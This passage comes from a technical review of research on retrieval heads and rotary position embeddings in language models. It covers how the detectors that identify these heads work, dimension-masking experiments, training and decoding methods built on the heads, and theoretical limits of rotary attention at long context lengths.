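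There is still good reason to expect some dependence on previous-token heads once copying has begun. Bayram's needles have the form "The secret passphrase is CODE", where CODE stands for five random characters. If the model splits the code into several tokens, their meanings don't determine which comes next. The copying head needs some record of their order, and a previous-token head is the obvious source. Finding the start of the code may depend less on previous-token heads, because that position could carry information from the whole preceding phrase, gathered by heads that attend more broadly.

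One could test this by removing the previous-token heads only while the model reads the needle. The model might then get the first token of the answer right but later tokens wrong. If it got the first token wrong too, finding the needle would also depend on those heads. The heads would have to stay active for the rest of the text, because damage to general language processing could also cause the model to fail.

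### Scoring attention from the question

A model has to find a passage before it can summarise or paraphrase it, just as it does before copying. But a head that helps it summarise or paraphrase won't necessarily attend to the exact token the model writes. For example, Feucht and colleagues found concept-level heads that attend to the end of a word.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention from the question, before the model writes anything:

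QR(h) = (1/|q|) Σ_(i in q) Σ_(j in D) a_h(i, j)

Here q is the set of tokens in the question, D is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and a_h(i, j) is head h's attention from token i to token j. The score is the average share of attention that question tokens give to the relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues computed it on 70 realistic questions about long chat histories instead of on artificial needles.

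In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking the 32 heads with the highest scores made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score did much less damage, although that score comes from the needle test itself. One possible explanation is that many heads can continue a copy once it has begun, so the model can lose some of them, but fewer heads can find the right passage from a question. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

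High attention to the right passage still doesn't mean that a head can tell it apart from similar ones. Suppose one head gives 30% of its attention to the right passage and 29% to a wrong one, while another gives them 10% and 1%. The question-based score prefers the first head, but the second separates the passages better. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, use a softmax over passages to reward this separation:

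C(h) = exp(s⁺/t) / (exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t))

Here s⁺ is the head's attention to the right passage, s⁻ its attention to each wrong one, and t a temperature. They ranked documents by the attention of the top eight heads. This matters most when many candidates are nearly identical. On a task of finding duplicate questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 82.3 with their heads, 74.6 with the question-based heads and 78.7 with all heads together. Averaged over 15 tasks, the scores with their heads and with the question-based heads differed by only 0.8 points.

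### How the detector changes the heads found

Bayram compared two detectors on the same models. The first checks whether a head attends most to the needle just before the answer begins, which mostly tests whether the head can find the needle. The second feeds the model the correct answer and measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle, which mostly tests whether the head attends there during copying.

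Bayram measures overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The table converts this to the share of each group's heads that are also in the other group. The last column gives the share expected if the two groups were chosen at random.

| Detectors compared | Model | Shared | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and question-based, top 32 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25% | 3% |
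| Copying and question-based, top 64 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50% | 6% |
| Before and during the answer | OLMo-2-7B | about 64% | about 8% |
| Before and during the answer | Qwen2.5-7B | about 36% | about 8% |

The groups overlap much more than chance would predict, but they are clearly not identical. A claim about a model's "retrieval heads" is therefore incomplete without the detector and threshold used to identify them.

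Which heads are identified as retrieval heads also depends on the language of the test. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), only 42% to 58% of the retrieval heads in three models appeared in all five languages tested. The choice of document may matter less. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that head scores in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters were highly consistent across documents, so one long text was enough to separate retrieval heads from local ones.

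Even within one answer, different heads copy different tokens. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying test separately at each generation step. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 13 heads copied per step, but 238 did so at least once. Masking the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores. This comparison favours the step-by-step selection, which uses a trial run to identify the heads that attend to the token the model is about to write.

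The active heads change from token to token, but they seem to come mostly from a pool of about 100, judging by the overlap that Lin and colleagues report between the active heads and a fixed list. The paper concludes that even a large fixed list misses most of the active heads, but its overlap measure divides the number of shared heads by the total number of distinct heads in the two groups. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the measure can't average more than about 0.13, even if every active head is on the list. The reported average is 0.124, which implies that the list contained about 95% of the active heads. The same calculation gives about two thirds for a list of 20.

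### Training and decoding with retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model. Their method, RetMask, generates one answer with the intact model and another with its retrieval heads masked, then trains the model to prefer the first answer. It doesn't require human ratings or a second model to judge the answers.

On the HELMET benchmark, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7. Masking the same number of other heads to produce the worse answers raised it only to 47.2, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. Citing sources and ranking passages had the largest relative gains, while simple recall was already above 95% and barely changed. The training questions averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495.

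The results were weaker in Qwen3-8B. At 128,000 tokens, RetMask raised the score by 0.9 points, but masking random heads raised it by 1.1. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker results to Qwen's retrieval scores being spread over more heads. RetMask trains the model to give better answers and doesn't act on the heads directly, so better scores don't show that the retrieval heads became stronger.

The decoding method DySCO uses retrieval heads while the model generates text and leaves its weights unchanged. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a task in which a model follows a path through a list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. In most steps, its question-based retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5%, but that connection received less attention, as one would expect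 when more tokens compete in the softmax.

DySCO therefore averages the attention of the retrieval heads at each step, selects the tokens that receive most of it, and adds log β to their scores in every head of the model. This multiplies their weights by β before the softmax rescales them. If the selected tokens had a share w of a head's attention, they now have

βw / (1 + (β − 1)w)

With β = 3, for example, a share of 10% becomes 25%. This happens in every head, including those that don't retrieve, so the rest of the model can also use what the retrieval heads have found.

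Ye and colleagues report relative gains of up to 25% over YaRN alone for Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks at 128,000 tokens. Each generation step takes about 60% more computation, but processing the long input accounts for most of the total, so the total rises by only about 4% to 6% for an answer of 8,000 tokens. The method can't help when the retrieval heads don't attend to the relevant passage, because it then strengthens attention to the wrong tokens.

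## Removing rotary frequencies from retrieval heads

A retrieval head has to find the relevant passage whether it lies 100 or 100,000 tokens back. If it matches by content, it should use its slow pairs, as the hand-built induction head does. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this by masking either the slow or the fast dimensions of retrieval heads.

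### Answering questions without the slow dimensions

Chiang and Yogatama first trained a single attention head to look up a query's value among randomly chosen keys. With RoPE, the learned queries and keys were small in the fastest-rotating dimensions. Removing those dimensions barely changed the loss, while removing the slowest raised it sharply. Neither pattern appeared without RoPE.

They then gave three trained models questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its attention from the question and answer to the instructions and documents scored above 0.5. This criterion is looser than the retrieval score from the needle test, because the head doesn't have to attend to the right document. The table gives the accuracy after masking some of the 128 dimensions in every retrieval head, averaged over trials with the answer in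 the first, tenth or last document.

| Dimensions masked | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| Fastest 16 | 55.0% | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| Fastest 32 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| Slowest 16 | 27.7% | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Slowest 32 | 15.2% | 36.6% | 0.6% |

The models hardly need the fastest quarter of these heads' dimensions for this task, but they depend heavily on the slowest quarter.

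In Llama and OLMo, the damage also depends on distance. With the slowest 16 dimensions masked, Llama's accuracy fell from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, but rose from 49% to 52% when it was in the last one, right before the question. Qwen's accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was, so its slow dimensions must also matter at short range. Bayram notes that in Chiang and Yogatama's tests, masking slow dimensions also hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that don't involve long documents.

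The three models store the two coordinates of each rotary pair 64 places apart, so the coordinates aren't stored in order of rotation speed. Chiang and Yogatama number the dimensions by speed, and Bayram lists a frequency-aware ordering as an improvement on their method. The difference matters little here because, even in memory order, the first 32 coordinates all come from the faster half of the pairs and the last 32 from the slower half.

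A more serious gap is that Chiang and Yogatama didn't mask random dimensions, or the same dimensions in other heads, so their results alone can't rule out that the slow dimensions matter in every head.

### Controls with random dimensions and other heads

Bayram added both controls in a preprint. The task was to recall a random five-character code from up to 4,096 tokens of text. OLMo-2-7B did this perfectly, but removing all 87 of its detected retrieval heads reduced recall to zero. Removing 87 other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 retrieval heads reduced recall to 0.58.

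Zeroing a few dimensions in one head at a time did nothing, because the remaining heads were enough. Bayram therefore zeroed the same number of dimensions in OLMo's 30 highest-scoring heads at once and tested recall on 200 prompts:

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
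| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions left recall at 1.00. Zeroing the slowest 16 in other heads of the same layers also left it at 1.00, so general damage to those layers is an unlikely cause of the drop in recall. But zeroing the slowest 16 in the retrieval heads lowered recall by only 0.115, so this control is weaker evidence about the much larger loss at 32. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9% with 16 dimensions zeroed.

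The rotary frequencies help explain why recall drops so steeply between 16 and 32 zeroed dimensions. OLMo-2 has a rotary base of 500,000, and at a distance of 4,096 tokens, 19 of its 64 pairs (38 dimensions) still keep at least 90% of a match's score. Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions leaves 22 of those 38, and zeroing the slowest 32 leaves only 6.

Recall seems to depend mainly on how many slow dimensions remain, even when Bayram chose which dimensions to zero at random. Zeroing 48 random dimensions leaves about 24 of the 38 slow ones, and recall is 0.87, close to the 0.885 with 22 left. Zeroing 64 random dimensions leaves about 19, and recall falls to 0.375. The 90% cutoff is arbitrary, but cutoffs of 50% and 80% give similar results.

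### Other models and other detectors

In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in 30 heads reduced recall to 0.31 on average over three random seeds. The effect was less specific than in OLMo, because perplexity on ordinary text rose by 10% and zeroing the same dimensions in other heads reduced recall to 0.92. When Bayram doubled the text to 8,192 tokens, recall was 0.22, compared with 0.28 in the matching run at 4,096. Bayram takes this as evidence that the dependence grows with distance, but a difference of 0.06 in a single run could easily be due to chance.

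The size of the effect depends on how many of a model's retrieval heads lose their slow dimensions. In Qwen2.5-14B, recall fell by 0.045 when Bayram changed 30% of the heads, by 0.585 when half were changed, and by 0.975 when all were. In Mistral-7B, changing 31% had almost no effect, but changing all of them lowered recall by 0.69. Bayram also changed about half the retrieval heads in each of five models, including Gemma-2-9B, and recall fell by between 0.125 and 0.72.

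The control failed in Mistral, however. Zeroing slow dimensions in heads that supposedly did no retrieval reduced recall to zero in one run and to 0.585 in another. Bayram attributes this to the detector, which checks attention just before the answer begins and had missed many of the real retrieval heads. With the detector that checks attention during copying, changing half of the heads eliminated recall, while changing the control heads did not affect it.

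In Qwen2.5-7B, the two detectors agreed on only 22% of the heads that either one found, and on 14% in the run that compared their effects. Zeroing slow dimensions still reduced recall to 0.075 with one set of heads and to zero with the other, so recall depended on these dimensions whichever detector chose the heads. The exact numbers are less reliable, since two nearly identical tests with the first detector in this model gave recall losses of 0.72 and 0.925.

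### Why the match has to rotate slowly

If a query and key line up perfectly in one pair of dimensions when they are at the same position, their match score in that pair falls to zero after a quarter turn and then becomes negative. The table shows how far five of the 64 pairs in a 128-dimensional head turn over 128,000 tokens, and the distance at which each pair's score first reaches zero.

| Pair | Turns, base 10,000 | Turns, base 500,000 | Zero at, base 10,000 | Zero at, base 500,000 |
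|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,372 | 20,372 | 1.6 tokens | 1.6 tokens |
| 33 | 204 | 29 | 157 | 1,110 |
| 49 | 20 | 1.1 | 1,570 | 29,500 |
| 57 | 6.4 | 0.21 | 4,970 | 152,000 |
| 64 | 2.4 | 0.05 | 13,600 | 640,000 |

Over 128,000 tokens, every pair of dimensions completes at least two turns if the base is 10,000, so no pair can support a match across the whole context. With a base of 500,000, the eight slowest pairs stay within a quarter turn, but only two of them keep 90% of a match's score at the full distance. A head that has to match at any distance in that context therefore has about 16 usable dimensions out of 128, though methods such as YaRN can slow the pairs further. Removing those 16 dimensions halved Llama's accuracy in Chiang and Yogatama's test, but their documents were far shorter than 128,000 tokens.

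Slow rotation can do more harm by creating false matches than by weakening true ones. With a base of 500,000, a perfect match in the slowest pair loses only 5% of its score over 128,000 tokens, but a key at right angles to the query, which should score zero, gains or loses 31% of a full match's score. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* gives bounds of the same form, in which a match loses at most 2ε² and an unrelated key gains or loses at most 5ε, where ε is smaller for slower pairs.

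In OLMo-2, the eight slowest pairs of dimensions turn by at most 0.04 radians over the 4,096 tokens of the test, so they give a head very little information about how far away a token is. This suggests that the slow dimensions mainly carry content, although Bayram describes them as encoding long-range position. A direct test would keep these pairs but stop their rotation, as Cheng and colleagues did with previous-token heads. If the pairs carry content, recall should still work.

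Zeroing a pair removes everything it contributes, including any separation of the start marker from other tokens. One slow pair provides this separation in Gemma's apostrophe head. Some of the lost recall could therefore come from heads that no longer attend to the start marker when they should.

### The rotary base and the number of retrieval heads

A larger base gives a head more slow pairs to match with, so one might expect more retrieval heads. Bayram set out to test the opposite idea, that a larger base prevents them from forming, and counted the heads in four models:

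| Model | Rotary base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

These counts don't support the idea that a larger base prevents retrieval heads, but they can't show what the base does, because no two of the models differ only in their base. The two LLaMA models also differ in training data, tokenizer and type of attention. Their counts differ by five heads, while Bayram's counts for OLMo-2 alone ranged from 81 to 95. LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 have the same base, yet one has almost twice as many retrieval heads as the other.

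Training data is an especially difficult confound. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that the distances between related tokens in the training data affect which frequencies a model uses. Two models with the same RoPE base could therefore use their low-frequency pairs quite differently.

The base may also limit how far retrieval heads can reach, even if it doesn't change how many there are. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that a rotary head's preference for similar tokens over random ones weakens with distance, and derives a minimum base for each context length. A model whose base is too small can keep a low perplexity on long texts but lose the ability to retrieve information from them.

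Bayram also counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form late and suddenly. But the first checkpoint already has about 100 of them, so these counts don't show when they first appear. In Pythia, induction heads form after about 2 billion tokens, far fewer than the 84 billion at the first OLMo-2 checkpoint.

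The later counts are also hard to reconcile with the finished model, where Bayram found only 87 retrieval heads. Bayram says counts depend on text length and threshold, but the reported variation in OLMo-2 is far too small to explain the difference. Later stages of training might have removed many of the heads, or the checkpoint analysis might have counted them differently. Until someone resolves this, the sudden rise is weak evidence about how retrieval heads develop.

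### Proofs about very long contexts

In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue that no choice of base can make rotary attention reliable at every length. They prove that, as the context grows, a rotary head becomes no more likely to favour near positions than much farther ones. Its ranking of tokens also becomes unreliable, because a key that outscores another at one distance may score lower at a different distance. In both cases the probability of failure approaches 0.5. Raising the base makes tokens easier to tell apart but positions harder.

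Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, explain where the 0.5 comes from, allowing for heads that use some pairs more than others. They consider the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong key at the same distance. Pairs that complete many turns within the context add near-random noise to this difference, with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of U/√2, where U² is the sum of the squared amplitudes of these pairs. The slow pairs favor one key more steadily.

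If the slow pairs give the right key a lead of 3, the noise reverses the order at about 2% of distances when U is 2 and at 24% when U is 6. In a longer context, more pairs turn many times and become part of the noise. Once all of them have, the right key has no steady lead and scores higher only half the time.

A head can therefore stay well below a failure rate of 0.5 at practical lengths if it puts most of its weight on pairs that have barely rotated. Retrieval heads seem to do this, which would explain how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored above 95% on simple recall at 128,000 tokens in Ma and Okazaki's tests. The proof describes what happens as the context keeps growing, so it doesn't contradict that result.

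Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, there is a context length beyond which either a score comparison's preference between two keys reverses too often, or moving a key by one token changes the score difference too little to detect. This result applies to one comparison in one head. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head only has to distinguish positions, and the induction head only has to recognise the right record.

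This division of labour avoids the conflict between the two requirements, but the previous-token head can still have false matches at other distances, which become more likely in longer texts. Du and colleagues also report experiments in which many heads and layers were not enough to overcome the limits they proved.

Reversals would also complicate labeling heads. According to *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), a rotary head could in principle act as an induction head at odd positions and as a duplicate-token head at even ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models didn't rule out such behavior.

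Wu and colleagues measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 long-context tasks to see which matters more in practice. Compared with the other tasks, reasoning tasks were more prone to reversed preferences, and tasks that require finding one of many keys were less sensitive to small changes in position. These comparisons are only between tasks, so reversals may still harm retrieval.

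They then weakened the fast pairs, or stopped their rotation, for tasks prone to reversals and strengthened them for the other tasks, without retraining. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen and 25 in Llama. But for each task they report the best of several settings, chosen on the same examples used to measure the gain, so chance probably accounts for some of the improvement. Even with this advantage, about a third of the tasks didn't improve.

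### Mixing rotary and unrotated heads

A model can also divide the two jobs between different kinds of head by leaving some heads or whole layers without rotation. Barbero and colleagues' p-RoPE instead divides them within each head, between its fast and slow pairs. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists several designs that mix different kinds of layer, including RNoPE and SWAN-GPT, which use RoPE only in some layers. Jamba and Kimi K3 combine full attention without RoPE with other kinds of layer.

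Liu and colleagues trained mixed models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens, and checked their main conclusions on a 3-billion-parameter model. The mixed models reached a lower training loss than models with only rotary attention. In most cases the best mix was three rotary heads to one unrotated head, and adding more unrotated heads worsened performance on longer texts.

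They hid a target in 4,096 tokens and checked whether it was among the 64 tokens that each head attended to most from the end of the prompt. Unrotated heads found the target more often than rotary heads did and were more likely to count as retrieval heads, which Liu and colleagues define as heads that need distant tokens as well as recent ones and those at the start. As the share of unrotated heads increased, the rotary heads attended to the target less often and concentrated on fewer tokens. The same division appeared when each layer was entirely rotary or entirely unrotated.

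Yet adding random noise to the rotary heads hurt long-context performance more than adding the same noise to the unrotated heads. Liu and colleagues conclude that unrotated heads locate information only roughly, because they spread their attention widely, and that the model needs the more focused rotary heads to reduce the resulting noise.

The induction circuit suggests another reason. If rotary heads supply the records of preceding tokens, disturbing them would also cause errors in the unrotated heads that match those records. This would explain why a model benefits from a few unrotated heads but does worse when most are unrotated. Liu and colleagues didn't look for previous-token heads, so this explanation remains a guess. One could test it by adding noise only to the rotary heads that attend to the previous token.

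The mixed design also makes longer texts than those in training easier to handle. Liu and colleagues limited the rotary heads to the most recent 4,096 tokens and let the unrotated heads attend to the whole text, with attention that was sharpened as the text grew. Without further training, this worked much better on long texts than rescaling the rotary frequencies. In another version, the rotary layers could attend to only the last 128 tokens, and the model still did better than a fully rotary one on long-context tasks, both within and beyond the training length. A window this short wouldn't harm a previous-token head and would remove any false matches farther back.
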